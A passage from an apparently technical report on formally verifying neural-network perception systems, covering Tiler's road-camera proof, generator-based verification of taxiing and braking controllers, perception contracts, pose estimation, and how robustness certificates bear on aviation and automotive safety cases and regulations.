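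Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein used bound propagation for the same purpose in 2020. Their method bounds the network's scores throughout an L∞ ball around an unfamiliar image. If no score in a ten-class network can exceed another by more than 0.5 in that ball, the network's confidence there is at most 15.5%. A system that abstains below 50% confidence would then abstain on every image in the ball, so an attacker couldn't get a confident answer by changing the unfamiliar image slightly.

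These are still local certificates, but they prove low confidence instead of a constant answer. Testing them on a collection of unfamiliar images gives an estimate of how often they will work on similar images. Choosing a representative collection is much harder for unfamiliar images than for ordinary test images, because unfamiliar inputs include everything the developers did not plan for.

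## What it takes to verify that a perception model is correct

A norm ball comes with at most one known right answer, the label a person gave the image at its centre. Proving a model right on every input it is meant to handle requires a definition of the right answer for all of them, including the ones nobody has looked at. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, engineers could write such rules in terms of distances, angles and speeds. Nobody knows how to write them for a perception model in terms of pixels, and a formula that did so would make the network unnecessary.

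In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) start from the state of the world instead of the image, so they know the correct output for each image. For example, if a camera is 20 cm to the left of a road's centreline, geometry determines the picture it takes, and the network should output that position when given the picture. They present the first proof that a neural network's output is correct, within a stated tolerance, for every input of interest.

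### States, images and true answers

Their specification has three parts:

- The state space S contains every state of the world that the proof should cover, such as every camera position within certain limits.
- The observation process g gives, for each state s, the set g(s) of images that the camera could take in that state.
- The function λ gives the true answer λ(s) for each state.

The feasible inputs are all the images that the camera could take from some state in S:

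{x : x ∈ g(s) for some s in S}.

The proof covers these images and no others. Given random noise or a photograph of a frog, the model may return anything.

Sometimes two states produce the same image. Suppose the camera takes identical pictures at 10 cm and 14 cm from the centreline because its pixels are coarse. Any answer is then at least 2 cm wrong for one of the two positions, however good the network. Yang and Rinard therefore define the error at an image x as the largest difference between the model's answer f(x) and the true answer for any state that could have produced x:

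e(x) = max |f(x) − λ(s)|, over all s in S with x ∈ g(s).

To verify correctness, they look for an upper limit on e(x) that holds for every feasible input.

### The Tiler algorithm

There are infinitely many camera positions, so no program can check them one by one. Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, checks them in groups:

1. Divide the state space into cells that leave no gaps.
2. For each cell, find the lowest and highest true answers, l and u.
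3. Find a box in pixel space that contains every image the camera could take from a state in the cell. The box gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value.
4. Use a neural network verifier to find limits l′ and u′ on the network's output over the whole box.
5. Compare the two ranges. The error in this cell is at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′.

For example, suppose a cell contains offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, and the verifier proves that the network's output lies between 9.8 and 10.6. The error is at most 0.6, the difference between the highest output and the lowest true offset. The largest actual error may be smaller, since the image with the highest output may not be the one with the lowest offset. Even a perfect network would get an error bound of 0.1, the width of the cell.

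Every feasible image comes from a state in some cell, so it lies in that cell's box. The largest bound over all the cells is therefore an upper limit on the error for every feasible input.

Tiler also works for classifiers. It proves that a classifier is correct in a cell if all the states there belong to one class and the verifier can certify that the classifier outputs that class throughout the box. No classifier can pass this test in a cell that contains two classes. For example, if a classifier decides whether the camera is left or right of the centreline, a cell of offsets from −0.05 to 0.05 contains both classes, so a thin strip along the centreline always remains unproved.

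### The road camera

Yang and Rinard tested Tiler on a simulated camera above a straight road with a centreline and two side lines. The camera's height is fixed, but its viewing angle can vary from −60° to 60° and its sideways offset from −40 to 40 units, a span of about 4 m at roughly 5 cm per unit. A network with two convolutional layers, trained on 130,000 simulated images, estimates the offset and angle from a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels.

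The upper half of every image shows a black sky. Each pixel in the lower half shows the point where a straight line from the pixel through the lens meets the road. As the camera moves within a cell, that point sweeps over a patch of road. Brightness changes across the road but not along it, so the left and right limits of the patch determine the darkest and brightest values the pixel can take.

The grid had 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 cells, each 0.1 units wide and 0.1° high. The verifier solved four optimisation problems for each cell to find the highest and lowest output for the offset and for the angle. This took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or a little over two processor-seconds per cell.

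The proved limit on the offset error was 12.66 units, or 15.8% of the 80-unit range, and the limit on the angle error was 7.13°. In 99% of the state space, Tiler's proved limit on the offset error was below 2.65 units, or about 13 cm.

The large worst-case figure comes mostly from the network's own errors. When Yang and Rinard sampled positions within every cell, they found an offset error of 9.12 units, about 46 cm, so no verifier could have proved a limit below that. The true maximum is between 9.12 and 12.66 units. "Correct" therefore means correct to within the proven limit of about 63 cm, which may or may not be good enough for a particular vehicle. The 99% figure also gives equal weight to every combination of offset and angle, although a car seldom points 60° away from its lane.

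Smaller cells give tighter bounds because they shrink both the range of true answers and the pixel boxes. Total solving time was lowest at a cell size of about 0.2. Larger cells meant fewer optimisation problems, but each was so much harder that the total time rose.

### Norm balls without gaps between them

Tiler's pixel boxes are L∞ balls, except that each pixel has its own radius. Yang and Rinard took their solver from research on robustness certificates and changed only the quantity it maximises or minimises. The same tool proves a different claim in Tiler because the balls come from cells that cover the whole state space, so together they contain every feasible input. Balls around test images leave unknown gaps between them. Each of Tiler's balls also has a known range of true answers, so the verifier can compare the output with the truth as well as with other outputs.

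These balls cover every input that the specification describes, but their total volume in the input space is zero. Each ball fixes the 512 sky pixels at zero, so it has no width in half of the 1,024 dimensions.

The computing time depends on the number of state variables instead of the number of pixels, so the calculation is feasible here, although covering every possible image would not be. But the time rises quickly with each added variable. If the camera's height could also vary, and Tiler divided that range into 1,000 steps, the grid would have 960 million cells, and the same 40 processors would need 15,000 hours, or about 20 months. A fourth variable with 1,000 steps, such as the camera's tilt, would take the total to about 1,700 years. Because the cells are independent, 40,000 processors could handle the third variable in 15 hours, but adding the fourth would require 40 million processors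 to finish in the same time. Wet tarmac, worn paint, shadows and other vehicles would each add at least one more variable.

### Learned image generators

Tiler requires an exact formula for the image taken from each position. Where no formula exists, a learned generator like the one Wu's team used can produce the image. In a correctness proof, the generator takes the true state as an input, so the verifier also has the correct answer to check against.

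In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) applied this idea to a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They collected 10,000 pictures in a driving simulator, reduced them to 16 by 16 pixels, and trained a generator to reproduce them from the car's distance and angle. Like Wu's team, they joined the two networks into one for the verifier. It checks whether the estimate can be more than 25 cm from the true distance anywhere within a cell of distances and angles.

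The verifier analyses both networks together, so it doesn't need a separate pixel box. A box lets each pixel vary independently, but in a real picture a moving edge changes neighbouring pixels in a fixed order. Keeping this dependence between pixels rules out some of the impossible images that loosen Tiler's bounds.

Of 400 cells, the verifier proved 218 correct, found counterexamples in 56, and could not decide the other 126. The run took 208 hours, with up to five cells in progress at once. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle at which the network fails, such as a position near the marker with the car turned slightly one way. Engineers can therefore use it without first working out what the picture shows.

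A second experiment included breaks in the painted line. The generator received an extra input, called a latent variable, which came to represent the width of the break during training. With the tolerance relaxed to 50 cm, a different perception network passed in only 89 of 242 cells, and 88 cells contained counterexamples. Serrano and colleagues describe the property they prove as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", meaning that it holds for the images their generator produces.

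#### From estimates to steering

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) verifies the behaviour of a whole aircraft taxiing system. A network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the runway's centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees from an 8 by 16 pixel view from the wing. A simple rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The image generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, which represent features such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

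The proof divides positions and headings into 16,384 cells. In each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles the system could output for any generated picture. The equations of motion then show which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeating this step shows everywhere it could go. Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10° reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

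This proof is about steering and doesn't require accurate estimates everywhere. The aircraft can still turn the right way when an estimate is off by several metres.

The main technical difficulty is that small overestimates accumulate. If an aircraft could reach part of a cell, the method assumes that it could be anywhere in that cell at the next step. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced this error by joining two or three steps into one large network before rounding up to whole cells. This shrank the final region for the taxiing aircraft from 661 cells to 240.

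They also verified emergency braking, using a generator with 3,072 outputs, which is 24 times as many as the taxiing one and the same number as a CIFAR-10 image. The state is the distance to a stopped car, up to 60 m, and the speed, up to 30 m/s. With a convolutional controller that acts 20 times a second, simulations found collisions from 3,463 of 10,000 cells. Some of these are unavoidable, since no brakes can stop a car at 30 m/s within a metre. One-step analysis proved no cell safe, even when the moving car was far from the stopped one and almost stationary, because the rounding let it creep forward one cell at a time. Three-step analysis proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. When the controller acted only five times a second, it caused slightly more collisions, but the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%. Most of the undecided cells at the higher rate were therefore undecided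 because of a limitation of the proof.

### Perception contracts

A controller can tolerate some error, and a perception contract states how much. Suppose a car is p metres to the right of the centreline, its camera system returns p + w, where w is the error, and at each step the car moves back by half of the returned value. Its new offset is

p − (p + w)/2 = (p − w)/2.

If p and w are both between −1 and 1, the new offset is also between −1 and 1. A car that starts within a metre of the centreline will therefore always stay within a metre of it if the estimate is never off by more than a metre. Ignoring the car's direction, the road-camera network would satisfy this contract, because Tiler bounds its error at about 63 cm.

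The tolerable error can also depend on the state. If the car is at the centreline, it stays within a metre of it even when the error w is 2 m in either direction. If the car is a metre to the right, it can tolerate an error of 3 m to the right, which makes it steer back too hard, but only 1 m to the left. A contract whose error limit varies with the state is easier to satisfy than one with a flat limit of 1 m.

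*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives a general definition. A contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of acceptable outputs from the perception system. For a chosen set of safe states and a chosen set of environmental conditions, it has to meet two requirements:

- The perception system's output always lies in M(x).
- If every output lies in M(x), the controller keeps the system within the safe states.

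The second requirement involves only the controller and the equations of motion, so engineers can prove it without analysing images. The first requirement is harder to prove. Researchers have usually built contracts from data, by recording how far the perception system's outputs are from the true values, so their evidence for the first requirement is statistical.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) uses both data and the safety requirement to build contracts for an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates. These systems have 6 and 12 state variables, too many for a fine grid like Tiler's. The method narrows down the states and environmental conditions under which the contract holds, and it identified a low sun as a condition that could make the system unsafe. It gives engineers a list of claims to test and a proof of what follows if those claims are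 true.

During operation, a controller knows the perceived value but not the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore proposes a learned function that takes the perceived value and returns a limit on its error, which the controller can use to leave a safety margin. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also starts from an observation and computes the set of states that could have produced it under the contract.

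### Runway markings and signs with six variables

A camera's full pose has six variables, three for position and three for angle. Two papers from 2026 handle all six by restricting the scene to a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or standard runway markings. The geometry then determines which pixels are white and which are black, which removes the need to learn a generator from examples.

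Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, trained networks to estimate the pose from such images. They measured a network's error at every pose on a grid and extended the result to the poses in between with the formula

error ≤ ε + (η + δ)(L₁L₂ + 1).

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same image. L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants for the image formula and the network. For a road sign, the largest error among 1.58 million poses was 375 mm. With a spacing of 50 mm, the formula gives an error limit of 434 mm. For runway markings scaled down to 30 by 10 cm, the limit was 2,033 mm with the camera at most 4 m away.

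The paper doesn't establish these limits for poses between grid points. It sets L₁ to 1 without deriving the value. In a black-and-white image, each pixel is either black or white, so an arbitrarily small camera movement can flip a whole pixel, and no finite L₁ exists. The paper also sets δ to zero because no two poses on the grid gave the same image, but poses much closer together than 50 mm can give the same image. Measuring the errors on the grid is still a very thorough test, and those errors make up most of each limit. They also show that the networks' worst errors are large. The median error for the runway markings was 128 mm, compared with 23 mm for one conventional geometric method, although that method failed to return a usable pose for a tenth of the images.

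*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) computes a set of poses that must contain the true one, without using a neural estimator. Before the camera is in use, the method divides the possible poses into boxes and computes, for each box, every pixel that the markings could turn white. When an image arrives, it discards each box that can't account for the image's white pixels, then narrows the remaining boxes using the positions of the markings' corners. The result is correct by construction if the camera behaves as modelled, and a smaller set is more precise.

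In a simulated landing, with the runway number "30" as the target, the final set took up an average of 0.16% of the volume of all possible poses. Volume is misleading here too, because a six-dimensional box with 0.16% of the volume still spans 34% of each variable's range if it is equally tight in all of them. For real pictures of a sign, after basic noise removal, the average was 1.17%. On the same assumption, that is 48% of each range, or nearly half a metre along each position axis.

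The table compares the systems in this section. Latent variables are listed separately because they have no physical unit.

| Study | Task | Pixel values | State variables | Cells, boxes or grid poses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Rinard | Position on a road | 1,024 | 2 | 960,000 | Offset error at most 12.66 on a range of 80 |
| Serrano and colleagues | Distance to a lane marker | 256 | 2 | 400 | Error at most 25 cm in 55% of cells |
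| Katz and colleagues | Taxiing | 128 | 2, plus 2 latent | 16,384 | Near the centre within 16 s |
| Cai and colleagues | Braking, 20 Hz | 3,072 | 2, plus 4 latent | 10,000 | Safe stop from 27% of cells |
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | Pose from model runway markings | 307,200 | 6 | Over 5.7 million | Stated limits of 2.03 m and 31.5°, not proved between grid poses |
| Ladner and colleagues | Pose in a simulated landing | 40,000 | 6 | 5,979 | Set with 0.16% of the pose volume |

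Ladner and colleagues need only 5,979 boxes for six variables, equivalent to dividing each variable's range into about four parts. Dividing each range into 1,000 parts would produce 10^18 boxes. Their boxes can be this large because their method tracks how each corner's position in the image depends on the pose, instead of giving every pixel an independent range.

### The modelled camera and the real one

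All of these proofs depend on a model of the scene and the camera, and for the road camera that model is certainly wrong. The specification requires every sky pixel to be exactly zero. If one sky pixel is a single brightness step higher, the image lies outside every box and the proof doesn't apply to it. Taken literally, a proof for "every feasible input" may not cover any photograph taken by a real camera.

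Learned generators have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Katz and colleagues trained theirs on flight simulator pictures of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. After seeing their first verification results, they narrowed the permitted range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because extreme values produced unrealistic pictures. This correction was sensible, but it changed the set of images that the proof covers. Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

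A perception model is written down, so people can test it. Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest picture their generator could draw to each training image. One of their two candidate generators drew only views that fell between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof with it would have left out much of the runway. They could detect this fault from the distances between the training images and the closest generated pictures. Because the test used the training images, it could reveal that the generator had missed a dash, but not that the training set contained no snow.

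Real cameras provide a stronger test. Ladner and colleagues took 138 pictures of a sign with an event camera, which records changes in brightness, while a motion-capture system measured the true pose. The true pose lay inside the computed set every time. If the pictures were independent samples of the conditions in which the model is used, this would put the failure rate below 2.2% with 95% confidence, but pictures from one laboratory are not such a sample. Santa Cruz and colleagues recorded 1,320 frames of their model runway but report the error for only 12 of them.

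The evidence for the camera model is therefore statistical, like the evidence from a labelled test set. The proof is still useful because it separates errors in the camera model from errors in the network. If engineers retrain the network, they can repeat the proof with the same camera model and don't need new photographs to validate that model. With ordinary testing, they have to run every new network on the test images again, and the tests can still miss a rare position at which the network fails.

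#### Making the model less exact

A specification can also allow an image to differ somewhat from the ideal one. Ladner and colleagues let up to 1% of the pixels differ, which is 3,072 pixels at their camera's resolution. They set this limit from experience with the camera, and they assume that noise never erases a pixel along the edge of the sign. Santa Cruz and colleagues use a similar allowance, and the affected pixels can be anywhere in the image. They acknowledge that a large object in front of the sign, or a change in the overall light, would exceed this allowance.

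Tiler could do the same by widening each pixel's range by a few brightness steps. The proof would then cover every image within that L∞ distance of a feasible one, so the norm ball would serve as an allowance for small errors in the camera model. The wider boxes would loosen the error bounds, and they still wouldn't cover an ordinary change in overall brightness unless brightness became a state variable.

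*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses more realistic three-dimensional scenes, learned from photographs and made up of as many as 750,000 coloured blobs. Its method finds a lowest and a highest value for every pixel as the camera moves or turns through a continuous range. The method thus performs Tiler's third step for a scene that looks like a photograph, but it doesn't bound a perception network's error. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) computes similar pixel ranges from a learned image model, and its examples include emergency braking.

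#### What remains unproved

Even with a perfect camera model, the proofs don't cover undecided cells or states beyond the chosen limits. The proofs also don't show whether a new image is feasible, and Yang and Rinard know of no practical test for this. They suggest instead checking whether the image lies in one of the boxes, which is easy. If it does, some feasible image lies in the same box, and the network's outputs for the two can't differ by more than the verified output range. An image outside every box has no guarantee, so a system could abstain on it.

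The results are often hard to compare with real operating conditions. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which introduces a dataset for vision-based landing, notes that earlier studies typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe the intended operating conditions in detail. Without those details, people outside the project cannot tell which landing approaches and weather the state space was supposed to include.

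Many perception tasks have no adequate state space. A few numbers can describe a camera's position relative to a painted line, but they can't describe every pedestrian, with every posture, coat and pushchair. Serrano and colleagues consider it impossible to specify correct pedestrian recognition formally in a way that a verifier could use. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) likewise reports that there is no established method for modelling the range of real images a system might encounter. Researchers instead use a narrower specification. Cai and colleagues, for example, would like to prove that a network recognises a car 5 metres ahead in every possible image of one, but they can state this precisely only for the images that one particular generator can produce.

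## What a certificate can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. Engineers who offer a robustness certificate as evidence have to know which step of the argument it supports. This is harder because "certified", "verified" and "robust" mean different things in machine-learning papers than in engineering.

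### "Certified", "verified" and "robust"

In neural network research, a prediction is certified when a program has computed a proof for it, whereas in aviation a product is certified when a regulator approves it. A classifier can therefore have a certificate for every test image even though no regulator has examined it. The abstract of a tutorial, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, uses the word in both senses. It describes formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of hardware and software, as a way "to certify safety of critical applications subject to stringent certification processes", and then uses "certification" to mean proving properties of machine-learning models.

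In the papers, "verified" usually means proved, but EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses it more broadly. In its concept paper on machine learning, verifying a trained model includes measuring its performance on test data, and EASA recommends testing the model against its requirements. An aviation engineer may call a model verified when it has passed tests but nobody has proved anything about it. Readers also need to check what "verified" describes. In the "formally verified robustness certifier" of Tobler and colleagues, it describes the program that issues certificates, and the networks that program certifies can still be wrong.

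"Robustness" causes the most trouble for certificates. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of slides from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, distinguishes three properties by the inputs they concern:

- Generalisation concerns new inputs within the operational design domain, the range of conditions that a component is designed to handle.
- Stability concerns inputs very close to the training examples, including adversarial ones.
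- Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain.

Under these definitions, a robustness certificate is evidence of stability. An engineer who asks for evidence of robustness may want to know how the model performs in heavy fog, but a norm ball around a clear image doesn't contain images of the same scene in heavy fog.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC warn in their standard 24029-2 (2023) that local guarantees "do not extend to other samples in the dataset". EASA's March 2024 concept paper describes formal methods as promising but "limited to local evaluations" in the current state of research.

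Other wording is easier to misread. Cofer's May 2023 slides present a joint project with EASA that proposed formal methods as a way to meet "a set of key certification objectives validated by EASA". A reader could take this to mean that EASA had validated the methods, when the phrase may refer only to the objectives. EASA states in its summary of the project that the report "does not recommend specific methods or tools". More recently, Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* offers "rigorous mathematical guarantees" about performance on unseen data. Such a guarantee is possible, but its value depends on which inputs it covers and how large an error it allows, which the phrase does not specify.

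### How people may read a certificate

These examples show that ambiguous wording exists, but not how often it misleads anyone. Cullen and colleagues consider the risk serious, arguing that today's guarantees "may provide more security theater than actual security". They worry mainly that an organisation with a certifiably robust model will see no need for other defences, even against attacks that the certificate doesn't cover.

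The claim that certificates create a false sense of security is plausible but untested. Cullen and colleagues don't measure how users understand certificates. Their closest evidence comes from differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published data reveals about any one person. Researchers in that field have studied how people's expectations of privacy affect their behaviour, and how explaining the method affects their confidence in it. Cullen and colleagues call for similar studies of certificates.

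One objection is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. Cullen and colleagues accept this but reply that marketing a certificate as definitive proof can make developers complacent and draw effort away from other defences. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on how organisations behave, which also needs to be measured. A second objection is that the methods are still research tools for specialists. Cullen and colleagues reply that specialists also need to understand the limits, and that managers without the technical background may overestimate a certificate's value.

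Their recommendations don't depend on settling this question:

- Researchers should present a certificate as an assurance about one type of change, up to one size, on one kind of data.
- They should put the radius in context. A radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know whether every other image in the dataset lies within that distance, or none.
- They should test on data that resembles the user's, since results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet may not carry over.
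- They should report computing time, memory and how well the work runs in parallel. The annual verification competition compares running times on common terms, but Cullen and colleagues point out that it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods.
- They should build open, auditable software. The suggested model is OpenDP, a shared library for differential privacy whose developers check both code and proofs.
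- Organisations should treat a certificate as one input to continuous risk management, alongside rules, automatic screening and human operators.

The type of change matters because an attacker doesn't have to limit changes using the certifier's norm. Suppose a classifier has an L∞ certificate at 8/255. Changing a single pixel value by 0.1 (25.5/255) exceeds that limit, but the change has an L2 size of only 0.1, which is smaller than any of the L2 radii in the first section's table. Cullen and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the certifier's can give users unfounded confidence.

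### What standards and regulators ask for

#### The international standard

ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers local properties, which concern one test input, and global ones, which concern all possible inputs. Its example of a local property is that every rotation of a car image by up to 5 degrees also gets the label "car".

Under the standard, a stability criterion has to establish whether the output stays stable throughout a specified domain, "not just for a specific set of examples". Certified balls around test images leave gaps between them, so they don't meet this criterion for the whole operating domain. The criterion also relies on prior knowledge of the expected output, which reflects the earlier point that a constant answer is desirable only where the true answer is constant.

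In their standard, ISO/IEC define a domain by attributes of the environment. For a system that captures faces, the attributes might be that the face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels and is more than 70% visible. A person can check these conditions in a picture, but no verifier can turn them into limits on pixel values. ISO/IEC acknowledge that global properties are harder to specify when single input values, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own.

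The standard pairs stability with sensitivity, the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. A useful classifier needs both, since the "frog" classifier is perfectly stable but not useful. However, the note on sensitivity seems to contain an error. It describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output in response to an informative change in the input, which is the opposite of what the definition implies.

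#### EASA and Collins Aerospace

The joint project on Cofer's slides was called ForMuLA, and its report appeared in April 2023. The team applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. They checked the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as its designers intended. According to Cofer, the properties included monotonicity, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as a given input rises.

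This evidence covered performance as well as local stability, but the network's inputs are sensor measurements. The network's output supports maintenance on the ground, so a mistake has less immediate consequences than one in flight. EASA lists scaling the methods to models with high-dimensional inputs as future work. Cofer calls perception the hardest kind of application to verify, because the networks are large and the requirements are difficult to write. The slides propose using formal assurance first on networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, "not images".

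#### EASA's concept paper

Issue 02 of the concept paper sets objectives for companies seeking approval for a machine-learning system. Several concern stability. The applicant has to verify stability over the whole operational design domain, including edge cases, and set acceptable levels for it using perturbations representative of that domain.

A benchmark radius such as 0.5 needs a justification. Suppose a camera adds random noise with a standard deviation of two brightness steps to a 32 by 32 colour image. The noise has a typical L2 size of 0.43, so a certificate at radius 0.5 would cover nearly all such noise. With three steps, the typical size is 0.65 and the same certificate would cover almost none. The developer therefore has to measure the camera's noise to know whether the certificate is relevant.

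A separate objective covers adverse conditions, such as snow and fog. It also requires tests on adversarial inputs and on inputs from outside the domain. EASA suggests that verifiers could help by finding adversarial examples for developers to add to the training data. This use does not require the verifiers' proofs.

EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. One formula in the concept paper puts this gap below

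√((D log(2N/D) + log(1/δ)) / N),

where N is the number of training examples, D measures the complexity of the family of models and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With a million images, a complexity of 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 23 percentage points. Reducing it to 1.4 points would take over 600 million images, and large networks are far more complex than this. EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose to be useful for neural networks and points to estimates from a large test set instead. As an earlier section showed, 10,000 independent test images give a margin of 1.4 points whatever the model's complexity. EASA's research project MLEAP, whose first findings fed into Issue 02, also treated representative data, generalisation and robustness as separate subjects.

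EASA's objectives are not yet binding. The agency describes its concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, and has since released a draft of Issue 03 for comment. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA opened a consultation on formal rules in November 2025, with a second proposal due in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet state which tools and methods satisfy the objectives. A company therefore can't assume that a certificate will count towards meeting them.

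#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life cycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't mention norms, radii or proofs. A certificate could be one such measure, but it would not show that the system is appropriately accurate or resilient to a changing environment.

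For aircraft and cars, the Act requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under its existing laws on those products, rather than applying Article 15 directly. EASA's proposed specifications do this for aviation. A road-sign classifier in a car would fall under vehicle-approval rules.

The original deadline for most other high-risk systems was August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing it in November 2025, and by March 2026 member states were discussing fixed dates. Denmark supported fixed dates in its comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

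| Document | Local stability | Performance over the operating domain | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Yes | Yes, as stability over a defined domain | Voluntary standard, current |
| ForMuLA report | Assessed for one network | Intended behaviour assessed for the same network | Research report, sets no requirements |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Yes, throughout the domain | Yes | Preliminary guidance and the basis for rulemaking |
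| AI Act, Article 15 | Only as protection against adversarial examples, where appropriate | Yes, as appropriate accuracy and robustness | Law since 2024, with compliance dates under revision |

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a programme that would give proofs a much larger part in AI safety. It requires a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model.

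A norm-ball certificate falls well short of this because it has no model of the world. It has only a verifier and a narrow specification, that the answer must not change. Yang and Rinard's proof for the road camera has all three components on a small scale, since it describes how the camera forms an image and what the true position is.

Andrew Dickson criticised such hopes in an August 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. He argued that a proof gives certainty about symbols, not about the physical world they represent. A strong guarantee about the world would need a model too complex to build for most of the threats that concern people, and hard-to-obtain measurements of the starting conditions. The road-camera proof, with its perfectly black sky, is an example of this problem in perception.

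Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered Dickson and other critics in early 2025. She stressed that the guarantees are relative to a world model and don't require a complete description of the world. Since both sides accept that a proof is only as good as its model, that narrows the disagreement to whether people can build models good enough to be worth proving things about.

For perception, the answer depends on the scene. Flat objects of known shape are the most favourable case, and the sign experiment of Ladner and colleagues suggests that good camera models are possible for them. Nobody has a comparable model of every pedestrian a car might meet, so Dickson's objection is hard to answer there. Better theorem provers would speed up the verifier but would not provide a description of what pedestrians look like.

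### A safety claim for a road-sign classifier

Suppose a manufacturer wants to support this claim: "On public roads in one country, in daylight and without snow, the classifier recognises a stop sign in time for the car to brake on all but 1 in 100,000 approaches."

Aviation researchers have studied what such an argument needs. NASA (2024) set out to identify the evidence necessary for machine-learnt components in aircraft. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues worked through an AI system that aligns an aircraft with a runway. Their approach builds on three "overarching properties": that the defined behaviour is what people want, that the system behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions, and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. A robustness certificate is mainly relevant to the second property.

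The table applies the same kind of analysis to the stop sign.

| What the manufacturer has to show | Main evidence | Does a certificate supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The operating domain includes the sign designs, distances and lighting that cars will meet | Road surveys and expert review | No |
| The right answer is clear for worn, half-hidden and advertising signs | Written labelling rules | No |
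| The test images represent the domain | A sampling plan and checks on the data | No |
| The classifier recognises unaltered signs | Tests on labelled approaches | No |
| Small pixel changes don't alter its answer | Norm-ball certificates | Yes, up to the radius |
| Changes of viewpoint don't alter its answer | Camera-motion certificates and road tests | Partly, for a flat sign and an ideal camera |
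| Rain, glare and dirt don't cause too many errors | Tests in those conditions | No |
| Stickers and paint don't cause too many errors | Tests with altered signs | Only if the change stays within the radius |
| The car's computer gives the same answers as the analysed model | Tests on the car's hardware and proofs that allow for rounding | Partly |
| The car behaves safely when the classifier abstains | Tests of the fallback | No |
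| The rest of the car finds the sign in the picture and brakes in time | Tests of the whole system | No |

The accuracy tests cost the most. To support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000. Extra frames from the same approach don't count as independent evidence, because a sign that is hard to read in one frame is likely to be hard to read in the next.

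Even a small sticker usually falls outside the certified ball. A sticker that changes all three colour values of each pixel in a 6 by 6 patch by 0.5 has an L2 size of 5.2, about ten times a certified radius of 0.5.

How much the certificates contribute depends on how often small pixel changes would otherwise cause a failure. Suppose the manufacturer expects 10 failures per million approaches, which just meets the claim. Of these, 6 come from misreading unaltered signs, 1 from small pixel changes and 3 from everything else. If the system certifies every camera image as it arrives, and the car responds safely to every abstention, the total falls to 9. Certifying only the test images would not remove that failure, because new camera images would almost always lie outside the certified balls around them.

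If small pixel changes caused 50 failures per million instead, the claim would depend on the certificates. A rate that high would suggest that someone was deliberately altering images inside the car's computer. An attacker with that access could replace the whole image with a picture of an empty road, so the manufacturer would also have to show that nobody can tamper with the camera feed.
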